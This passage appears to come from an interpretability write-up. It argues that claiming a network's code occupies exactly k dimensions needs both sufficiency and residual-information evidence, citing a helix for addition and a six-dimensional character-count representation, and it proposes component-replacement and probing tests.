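A claim that a code occupies exactly k dimensions therefore needs evidence that k directions are enough for the network's purpose and that nothing usable remains outside them. The helix is approximately enough for addition, but it leaves out information usable for other tasks. For the character count, six dimensions were enough to change a line break, but 5% of the variance of the averages lies outside them, and some of the count may still be readable there. A fuller test would repeat the replacement with one to ten components, then remove the smallest set that works and train new linear and nonlinear probes on the remainder.
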